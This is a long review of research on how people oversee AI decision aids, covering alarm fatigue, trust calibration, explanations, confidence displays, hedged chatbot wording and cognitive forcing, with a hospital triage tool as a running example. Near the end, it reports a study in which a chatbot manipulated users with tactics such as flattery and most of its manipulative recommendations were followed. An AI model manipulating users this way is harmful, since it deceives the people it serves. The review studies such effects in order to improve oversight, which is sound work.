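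If every check is equally burdensome, it is worth the nurse answering every alert when a missed case is more than 6.5 times as bad as a check (585 ÷ 90). Missing a deadly condition is surely that bad, so answering every alert makes sense if the nurse has the time. But at ten minutes a check, 585 alerts take about 98 hours, which may be taken from the care of other patients who are also in danger. Ignoring most alerts can then be reasonable, particularly if a glance at the patient is enough to rule out many of them.

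The absence of an alarm, by contrast, is misleading for only 10 of 9,415 patients, about one in 940, so a nurse could work for months without learning that it is ever wrong.

The provider can move the threshold, the risk score at which the alert fires. The figures below assume that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group of patients.

| Threshold | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
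|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 43 | 57 | 10 | 81% |
| High | 73 | 27 | 99 | 42% |
| Original | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Low | 97 | 3 | 1,485 | 6% |

Each time the threshold is lowered, the number of false alerts per extra case caught rises. Going from the very high threshold to the high one adds about 3 false alerts for each extra case caught, the next step adds about 23, and the step to the low threshold adds about 141. Only the threshold differs between rows, so the model is equally good at telling patients apart in all of them.

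These figures also depend on nurses answering the alerts. If nurses answer every alert at the high threshold, 73 patients are found. The original threshold gives 90 true alerts, so nurses would have to answer at least 82% of them to find more patients, since 81% of 90 is just under 73. If false alarms lead to disuse, the share of true alerts that nurses answer should fall as the threshold is lowered. A provider could test this by running the same model at two thresholds and counting both the alerts and the patients who get help.

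A more urgent sound would not help nurses pick out the 90 true alerts, because it would also accompany the 495 false ones. Lee and See cite evidence that urgency makes people respond more, even to warnings with a high rate of false alarms. Showing the reading that triggered an alert at least gives nurses something to judge the alert by.

### Matching trust to capability

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust matches a system's capability. *Calibration* is whether the level of trust fits the system's capability. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and situations or only to the system as a whole.

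Suppose the triage tool is right for 94% of adults and 54% of children, and one patient in ten is a child. Its overall accuracy is then 90%. A nurse who expects 90% accuracy from every label has well-calibrated trust in the tool as a whole, but would accept labels for children that are barely better than a coin toss. If the nurse's trust had good resolution and specificity, the nurse would discriminate better between labels to accept and labels to question.

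This leads to the prediction that printing "90% accurate" on the screen should raise or lower acceptance for all patients alike, whereas showing past accuracy separately for adults and children should help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Lee and See advise designers to show how past performance depends on the situation, and to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

Displays can also raise trust for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In studies that Lee and See review, more realistic images led people to rely more on a system that pointed out targets, and detailed pictures made pilots more likely to follow advice blindly. Apparently, neither the realism nor the detail indicated reliability. In a different experiment, brightness did show how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave the reliable sources more weight.

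Trust also depends on operators' past experience with a system. Operators may stop using one they distrust, and then see too little of it to change their minds. Lee and See report that low reliability at the start leaves trust and reliance lower even after the system improves. If two wards use the same version of the triage tool but one began with a faulty release, they are likely to rely on it differently, and a provider that compared only their current screens would miss the reason.

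### When a check is worth making

The cost-benefit account treats checking as a choice. People check an output when checking is cheap and an error would be costly, and otherwise they let it through. In symbols, a check is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from accepting it, and *c* is the cost of the check.

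Suppose the tool is wrong 10% of the time, a check reveals half of its errors, and an accepted error causes ten minutes of extra work. A check then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 600 = 30 seconds. If the readings are behind two menus and take 40 seconds to find, checking isn't worth the time. If they appear beside the label and take 5 seconds to read, the same nurse using the same model should check every time.

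Over-reliance should fall when a screen makes checks quicker or more revealing, and when errors matter more to the operator. The experiments on what the screen shows test parts of this prediction. A warning that the tool can make mistakes should lead to more checks only if it raises the nurse's estimate of *p*.

Lee and See discuss a proposal by Neville Moray that operators who monitor imperfectly, and so miss an occasional failure, may be striking the best balance between the effort of monitoring and the probability of failure. But the best balance depends on whose effort and harm are counted. The nurse spends time checking the label, while the patient bears most of the harm if it is wrong, so what is reasonable for a nurse under time pressure may still be unsafe.

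People can also get the estimates wrong. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) attributes some misuse and disuse to operators who misjudge the value of the automated and manual options. That work concerns whether to use automation at all, but people can make the same mistake with a single label. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, report that a long period without bad consequences can produce what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A nurse who never hears what happened to the patients sent to wait may come to believe that *p* is close to zero. If so, regular feedback on outcomes should increase checking even when the screen stays the same.

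### What effective oversight requires

These theories cover different parts of the operator's job. Sterz and colleagues bring the parts together in four conditions, all of which a person needs in order to oversee a system effectively:

- enough knowledge of the situation, which they call epistemic access;
- the power to change the outcome, or causal power;
- self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive;
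- fitting intentions, which include the motivation to do the job properly.

A nurse can have three of these and still fail to reduce harm. For example, if the override button does nothing, clearer readings will not reduce the harm from wrong labels. Sterz and colleagues call controls that have no effect "pseudo-options".

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work with a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The framework divides oversight into monitoring and intervention, and lists three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention. Attention falls mainly under detection, and motivation partly under capability, which includes the operator's willingness to act.

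| Precondition | What the triage screen can affect | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Whether the readings appear with the label | A measurement nobody took |
| The operator detects it | Where a change appears and how it stands out | Exhaustion, or too many patients |
| The operator interprets it correctly | Units, and what "can wait" means | Gaps in clinical training |
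| The operator is capable of intervening | Which users have permission to change a label | A manager who discourages overrides |
| Intervention is feasible | The number of steps and the time allowed | No doctor free for a second look |

Sterz and colleagues connect the technical features they discuss, such as override options and explanations, only to knowledge and power. They connect attention and motivation to personal factors, including exhaustion and training, and to working conditions such as job design. That division seems too strict for attention, since alerts in the interface are meant to attract it.

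In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) argue that interfaces can also support motivation. In four small workshops, they gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases. A screen that put those cases first might keep people engaged, but the workshops ended with paper mock-ups, so the study did not measure whether such a screen would help people catch more errors.

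A lack of real choice may also affect how operators see their role. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These perceptions could plausibly lead to worse oversight, but this is unproven. For now, the case that an interface can affect operators' knowledge and power is strong, but the case that it can affect their motivation is much weaker.

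Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting oversight. Its fields cover which signals reach the overseer, how often monitoring happens, who has authority to intervene, and how the monitoring tools can fail. When they filled it in for a hiring system, they noticed that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. A provider could use these fields in its interface description.

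### Opposed effects

Theory predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. Lee and See cite some evidence that trust drops quickly once reliability falls below a certain level, but estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%. They conclude that there is no single level of reliability below which people stop using a system. Parasuraman and Riley found that interactions between factors, and large differences between individuals, make the use of automation hard to predict.

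This becomes a serious limitation when one design change has two opposing effects. Putting the readings beside a label makes it easier to check, which should reduce over-reliance. But concrete detail can also increase a nurse's trust in the display, and she may then check less. Requiring a written reason for each override could make nurses think harder, or, as Sterz and colleagues warn, discourage them from overriding at all. Asking people to stay involved can also add to their work. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

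Improving the model creates the same difficulty. Operator B caught 14 of the tool's 20 errors in 100 cases and missed 6. Suppose a new version makes only 8 errors in 100 cases. If B still catches 70% of them, 2 or 3 get through. But B now sees fewer mistakes and may check less carefully. If B catches only 25%, 6 get through, as before, and at any lower rate patients are worse off with the more accurate tool. Bainbridge's argument and the attention account both give reasons to expect B's catch rate to fall, but neither predicts by how much, so the provider would have to measure it with nurses using the tool.

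## Experiments on what the screen shows

Researchers have made such measurements for many kinds of display, though seldom with nurses. In a typical experiment, they recruit people online, give them an AI whose errors the researchers know in advance, and change one thing on the screen. If the change helps people spot errors, the rate at which they accept wrong outputs should fall relative to the rate at which they accept right ones. Often the two rates rise or fall together instead.

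### Confidence scores

A confidence score is an AI's estimate of the chance that its output is right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 crowd-workers to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 people, participants made a prediction, saw some information from an AI, and then chose between their prediction and the AI's. The AI was right in 75% of trials, and the participants' first predictions were right in 65%. Half of the participants also saw a confidence score, stated as the number of times out of 10 that the AI was right about similar people.

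Participants who saw the AI's confidence score switched to its prediction more often when the score was above 80%. At lower levels, the score made little difference. Participants who didn't see the score switched at about the same rate at all confidence levels. In Lee and See's terms, the score improved the resolution of people's trust.

It did not make their final answers more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the participants, so their own answers were no better than the AI's. When the AI was confident, they seldom disagreed with it. The experiment reports reliance by confidence level and does not separate over-reliance from under-reliance.

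A low score might be more useful to a triage nurse than it was to these crowd-workers, because the nurse sees the patient and so has information the tool lacks. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested a mild version of this advantage by giving some participants a fact their AI lacked, the person's marital status. This made no significant difference to how often participants switched.

A score also has to be calibrated, meaning that outputs marked 90% are right about nine times in ten. Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that their language model's raw scores were poorly calibrated and corrected them before the experiment. When the researchers split 50 product reviews at the median corrected score, 7 of the AI's 8 errors fell in the lower half. Someone with time to check only 25 reviews could have caught nearly all the errors by checking those with the lowest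 scores.

### Explanations

Bansal and colleagues mainly studied what explanations add to a confidence score. About 100 crud-workers in each condition judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 law-school admission questions with an AI that was right 65% of the time. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the law questions.

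No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the score alone. On beer reviews, for example, people averaged 89% with the score and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Under-reliance therefore fell and over-reliance rose, which the average accuracy doesn't show.

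The design of the law questions may explain this. The researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at the same length, so participants could not tell a good answer from a bad one by how persuasive the argument on the screen was.

The team also tested a display that added an argument for the second-best answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as a designer would want, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

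In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) had more success reducing overreliance with explanations that were easy to check. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

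In an experiment with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, but the researchers found no reduction in the small and medium ones. Directions in words ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. In a further test, the path turned blue once it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to 0%. However, only 15 people saw that version, and each would have seen about three wrong suggestions. In another experiment, with 114 people, raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced over-reliance.

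These results fit the cost-benefit account of checking. Highlighting makes checking easier, the blue line makes a check more likely to reveal the error, and the larger bonus makes accepting an error more costly. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. However, accuracy rose in the largest mazes, so people were probably not just rejecting more suggestions indiscriminately.

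A triage screen could expose the AI's error, as the maze path did, or hide it, as the law arguments did. If the label "can wait" appears beside a dangerously low oxygen reading, the nurse can see the conflict. A sentence such as "symptoms consistent with minor illness" gives the nurse nothing to check.

Ordinary explanations have not done much better in newer work. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. They were 49.8% accurate after seeing its answer and 48.8% accurate after seeing the explanation, even though their confidence had risen. If the AI was as accurate in the experiment as it had been in the past, participants must have rejected at least a third of its right answers. The more confident they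 were beforehand, the less likely they were to adopt an answer that conflicted with their own. Their main problem was apparently under-reliance, which the explanation didn't fix.

### Wording and source links in chatbot answers

A chatbot can express confidence in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how the phrase introducing an answer affected how often people relied on it.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
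|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Phrases that many people would treat as synonyms differ by 32 points here. The percentages are all multiples of four, so there may have been as few as 25 judgements per phrase. That makes the exact gaps somewhat uncertain, but the overall range is too wide to be due to chance.

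These figures show how wording changes acceptance. Whether it also helps people tell right answers from wrong ones depends on when the system hedges. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, gets 80 right and hedges 20, and that people accept 84% of its plain answers and 4% of its hedged ones. If it hedges at random, people accept 68% of both the right answers and the wrong ones. If it uses the same wording but hedges 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, people accept 76% of the right answers and 36% of the wrong ones.

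Hedging can reduce people's acceptance of a chatbot's wrong answers to medical questions more than their acceptance of right ones. People who never see the chatbot may still do better on the questions it gets wrong than people who see its hedged answers.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked at two other features of chatbot answers: explanations and links to sources. They gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The chatbot answered half of the questions correctly. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

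| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the chatbot's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. The differences between rows are more informative than the levels themselves. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Links without an explanation increased acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and reduced acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

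Most participants, 189 of 308, never opened a link. Among people who had links beside a wrong answer, those who opened at least one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of that gap may be because those who did were already more careful. Even among those who clicked, nearly two-thirds stayed with the chatbot's mistake. The links in this experiment were all real and mostly accurate, and a provider can't assume the same of its own system's links.

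Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil followed a "yes" with population figures that implied "no". People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. As with the maze path that crossed a wall, explanations helped when they let people see the error.

Users told right answers from wrong ones best when shown only links, but links alone would not always lead to the most right final answers. Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong ones by 8.7. On those figures, the explanation increases the number of right final answers if the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. A provider that counted only right final answers would therefore add the explanation to almost any usable chatbot, and its users would catch fewer errors.

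### Chatbots and dashboards

Some providers now offer a chatbot in place of a dashboard of charts. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, compared the two in an experiment with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used either a dashboard or a chatbot to answer questions about the same simulated factory data, in three tasks of increasing difficulty. The first was to find the day with the lowest consumption.

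| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

The chatbot was clearly faster on the easiest task, and managers found it less demanding overall. Both advantages shrank as the tasks got harder. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard keeps many figures in view, while a chatbot user has to remember earlier replies or scroll back to them. Neither interface was reliably more accurate overall. The paper is inconsistent about accuracy on the easiest task, where the interval for the difference excludes zero but the discussion treats the difference as non-significant.

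Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain some of the change. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a current model might do better on the hardest task.

The more serious limitation for safety is that the experiment measured how willing managers said they would be to act on what the interface told them, not whether they accepted wrong outputs. They were about equally willing to act on the chatbot or the dashboard alone, and more willing to act on the chatbot if they could first verify its answer with another tool. That is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would verify answers on a busy shift.

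### When the parts of an AI agree

An AI that combines several kinds of data can also show a separate result for each. A triage tool might display one label based on the typed symptoms and another based on the monitor readings, beside the combined label. A conflict between the separate labels might warn the nurse that the combined label is doubtful.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with used cars. They asked 240 German-speaking adults with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking price of each of 16 cars was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the correct answers beforehand. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from everything together. Its overall verdict was correct in 75% of trials.

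All participants saw the overall verdict. Half also saw the two partial verdicts, and half of each group saw written explanations, which made four groups of 60. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the shares of trials that Mishra and colleagues published.

| Display | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Discrimination | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 points | 61.8% |
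| With partial verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 points | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 points | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

Anyone who had accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, about 8 points more than the best group, so the fullest display was less successful than it looks in the last column. Across all four groups, participants overrode 28% of the right verdicts and 39% of the wrong ones. Because right verdicts were three times as common, more than two-thirds of all overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

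The rise in appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9% also required almost no improvement in judgement. With the fullest display, people accepted 9.6 points more of the right verdicts and 8.3 points more of the wrong ones. If acceptance had risen by 9.6 points for both, appropriate reliance would still have risen by 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 9.6 = 4.8 points, compared with the actual 5.1.

Per 100 trials, the fullest display led to about 7.2 fewer needless overrides and 2.1 more accepted errors than the plain display. It therefore does less harm only if an accepted error is less than about 3.5 times as bad as a needless override. That may well be true for someone pricing a used car, but in triage the ratio is probably higher.

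Explanations had a statistically significant effect on appropriate reliance, while the effect of partial verdicts fell just short of significance. Partial verdicts raised acceptance of right verdicts from 69.8% to 74.7%, but they also cut the share of wrong verdicts that people overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. Explanations raised acceptance of right verdicts by a similar amount and lowered overrides of wrong verdicts from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could be due to chance. The data do not show that explanations affected right and wrong verdicts differently, so explanations can't be credited with improving error detection.

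Almost all of the partial verdicts' effect came from cases where they agreed with each other. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the AI was right, but people treated it as confirmation.

| Partial verdicts | Measure | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Right verdicts accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
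| Agree | Wrong verdicts overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagree | Right verdicts accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagree | Wrong verdicts overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Both partial verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake, but on a screen they look like two independent judgments. Two matching labels in a triage tool could give the same false impression.

The experiment is less informative about disagreement between the parts. In a deployed system, such disagreement may well be a sign of error, but the researchers deliberately removed that link. Participants also never learned which answers were right, so they could not have discovered such a link. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing partial verdicts only when they conflict and stating what a conflict means for reliability, but they tested neither idea. They cite earlier experiments in which people discriminated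 better after seeing how likely a particular output was to be right, or where the AI tended to make mistakes. These results give some support to confidence displays, even though Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found no gain in accuracy.

### Clinicians

Clinicians can check an AI's output against their own knowledge, so they might use explanations better than crowd-workers do. In an experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists inspected 50 chest X-rays for signs of a lung lesion. Those who saw the AI's output with an explanation reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw the output alone.

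Balanced accuracy is normally the average of the share of diseased patients that the reader detects and the share of healthy patients that the reader clears. Both groups detected disease at the same average rate, 90.4%, so the explanations did not help radiologists find more disease. The whole improvement must have come from healthy patients, and the figures imply that radiologists cleared about 77% of them with explanations and 68% without. Clearing more healthy patients is a benefit because a false alarm can lead to further scans and worry.

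In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the systematic review that describes this experiment, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The study it rated most rigorous tested non-experts and measured their understanding, trust and satisfaction, which are poor substitutes for measuring whether a doctor catches an error.

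The type of explanation may determine which errors a clinician can see. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews about an AI that judges how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions but gave them little help in judging the reasoning behind the overall stage. Participants trusted another type most because it resembled clinical reasoning, but it took more mental effort to use. These findings are participants' impressions, so they are better for generating ideas than for choosing a display.

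Some medical experiments cannot detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation noted in the paper. In such a trial, anything that makes clinicians more willing to accept advice will look like an improvement, even an explanation that would have led them to accept wrong advice. A provider that cites an accuracy gain from such a trial should also state how many wrong outputs the trial contained.

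### Pooled results

Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but showing an explanation with the AI's prediction helped no more than showing the prediction alone. They also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone.

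These findings are compatible because an AI can improve a person's decisions even when the two together perform worse than the AI alone. In the used-car experiment, even the best group scored below the AI's 75%. Where the law requires human oversight, a hospital cannot use the AI alone, so whether nurses with the AI outperform it matters less to the hospital than whether a particular screen helps them catch errors.

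An average over all explanations is also a poor guide to any particular one, because it combines displays that make errors visible, like the maze path, with displays that are equally persuasive for any answer. The experiments give reasonable grounds for preferring the first kind, but much weaker grounds for assuming that an explanation will help just because the screen has one.

### Short tasks and frequent errors

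Participants in these experiments met wrong outputs far more often than many operators do at work.

| Experiment | Cases per person | Wrong outputs per person |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, incomes | 40 | About 10 |
| Bansal and colleagues, reviews | 50 | 8 |
| Bansal and colleagues, law questions | 20 | 7 |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, small and medium mazes | 30 | 6 |
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | 8 | 4 |
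| Mishra and colleagues, used cars | 16 | About 4 |

The reason for this is practical. If the used-car AI had been wrong 1% of the time, each participant would have had to see 400 cars to encounter four errors. At the experiment's minimum of 20 seconds per car, that would have taken more than two hours.

But because the error rates in these experiments were high, they don't cover the situation that worried Bainbridge, in which a long run of good performance makes people stop looking. A highlighted reading that helps someone catch an error in the tenth case may not help in the thousandth, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

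The stakes were also low. The used-car participants received a fixed payment regardless of their answers, and those who predicted incomes gained 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. The maze experiment suggests that people check more when they have more to lose from errors, so a nurse might be more careful than a crowd-worker. But a nurse also has other patients waiting, and each check takes time away from them. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

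A persuasive display would also score better if the AI made fewer errors. If people behaved exactly as they did with the used cars but the AI was right 99% of the time, the fullest display would lead to about 950 fewer needless overrides and 8 more accepted errors in 10,000 cases. Appropriate reliance would rise by more than 9 points. The 8 extra errors would barely affect the score, but in an emergency department they could involve the patients who most needed someone to overrule the tool.

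## Experiments on when advice appears and how much effort acceptance takes

A provider can also change when the output appears, or what the operator must do before accepting it, without changing the content of the screen. One reason to do so is that seeing an output can strongly sway even specialists.

### Radiologists and wrong ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

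| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI rating was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still misrated over half of the images. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

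These figures only approximate over-reliance rates, because BI-RADS has more than two categories and a radiologist could replace one wrong rating with another. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer experiment in which ten readers interpreted 60 cases unaided and again with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. For cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. These were errors of omission, apparently because readers were reassured when the tool showed nothing.

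The same readers raised fewer false alarms on healthy patients whom the tool had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them with the tool and 21% without it. The tool displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a mark with a low score may have reassured readers more than it worried them. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because everyone read the cases without the tool first.

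*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers of brain scans and found that false alarms did sway inexperienced readers. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, they judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Experience seems to give some protection, but the mammography results are a good reason not to depend on it.

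### Judgement first or advice first

An obvious remedy is to hide the output until the operator has made a judgement. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers, clicked a button to reveal the output, and could then revise their answers.

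When the AI flagged a finding, the advice-first group reported it 71% of the time and the judgement-first group 65%. Most of the gap came from findings not critical to the animal's health, where the rates were 76% and 65%. The gap was smaller for critical findings, at 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over those anyway.

The flag affected what radiologists reported, independently of the AI's confidence. The AI flagged a finding once its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the advice first reported 48% of findings just above that threshold and 20% of those just below it, although the AI's confidence was nearly the same. Those who made their own judgement first reported 40% and 25%. A provider that describes a flag should therefore also state its threshold.

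The eight radiologists rarely reconsidered after judging first. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the AI's. The order seems to have protected them from the AI's mistakes largely by making them ignore the AI. Ignoring it is a disadvantage when the AI is accurate, and this one was right on 94% of findings, compared with 91% for the advice-first group and 90% for the judgement-first group.

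Radiologists took an average of 189 seconds per X-ray when they saw the advice first and 191 seconds when they recorded their own judgement first, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected the extra step to slow them down. Times varied so much between radiologists that the experiment could have missed a real difference.

Every answer on the form also defaulted to "no". Because the AI flagged only 11% of findings, someone who changed nothing would have agreed with it 89% of the time. High agreement on such a form is weak evidence that anyone considered the AI's output.

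People who revise their judgments may do so for different reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents could change their first rating, or their confidence in it, after seeing an AI's output. Sometimes they changed a rating because the output showed something they had missed, and about as often because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. If a triage nurse enters "can wait" and the tool gives the same answer, the nurse may feel surer without having looked at the patient again.

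### What cognitive forcing makes people do

Asking for a judgement first is one form of cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared it with two other forms. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove.

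| Version | What happened before the participant could use the AI's suggestion |
|---|---|
| On demand | The participant had to click a button to see it |
| Update | The participant had to answer alone, and could then change the answer |
| Wait | The participant had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image |

For comparison, some participants immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with a confidence figure, and others had no AI. The results below are from the task of choosing which ingredient to remove. Ratings run from 1 to 5.

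| Measure | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right answer, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.78 | 3.62 | 3.13 |
| "The system was complex" | 2.64 | 2.95 | 3.19 |

Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had never seen the AI. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged, so the improvement when the AI was wrong must have come with a decline when it was right. The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so a provider can't use this experiment to choose among them.

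The forcing versions reduced satisfaction modestly on average. Participants found them significantly more complex, but the drop in how much they wanted to use the system was not significant. However, Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A provider that chose its interface by user ratings could easily pick the one with which users catch the fewest errors.

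The study did not measure completion time, but the delay from the waiting version is easy to calculate. If the triage tool delayed each of its 585 alerts by 30 seconds, nurses and patients would wait almost five hours in total.

The benefit also differed between groups. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 50% to 37% among the rest, but the second drop was not statistically significant.

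### Later tests, including writing tools

Some later experiments also found benefits. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a forced pause when users' trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance and made final decisions more accurate. A 10-second "AI is thinking..." message when trust was low did neither. Delay alone is evidently not enough, and it may matter whether the operator is currently too trusting or too sceptical. To use this approach, a triage tool would need a way to measure the nurse's trust, and asking the nurse would add a step.

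Other tests have been less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery. Participants with no protection followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. A third group got the same warning but also had to write a reply, and its results did not differ detectably from the unprotected group's.

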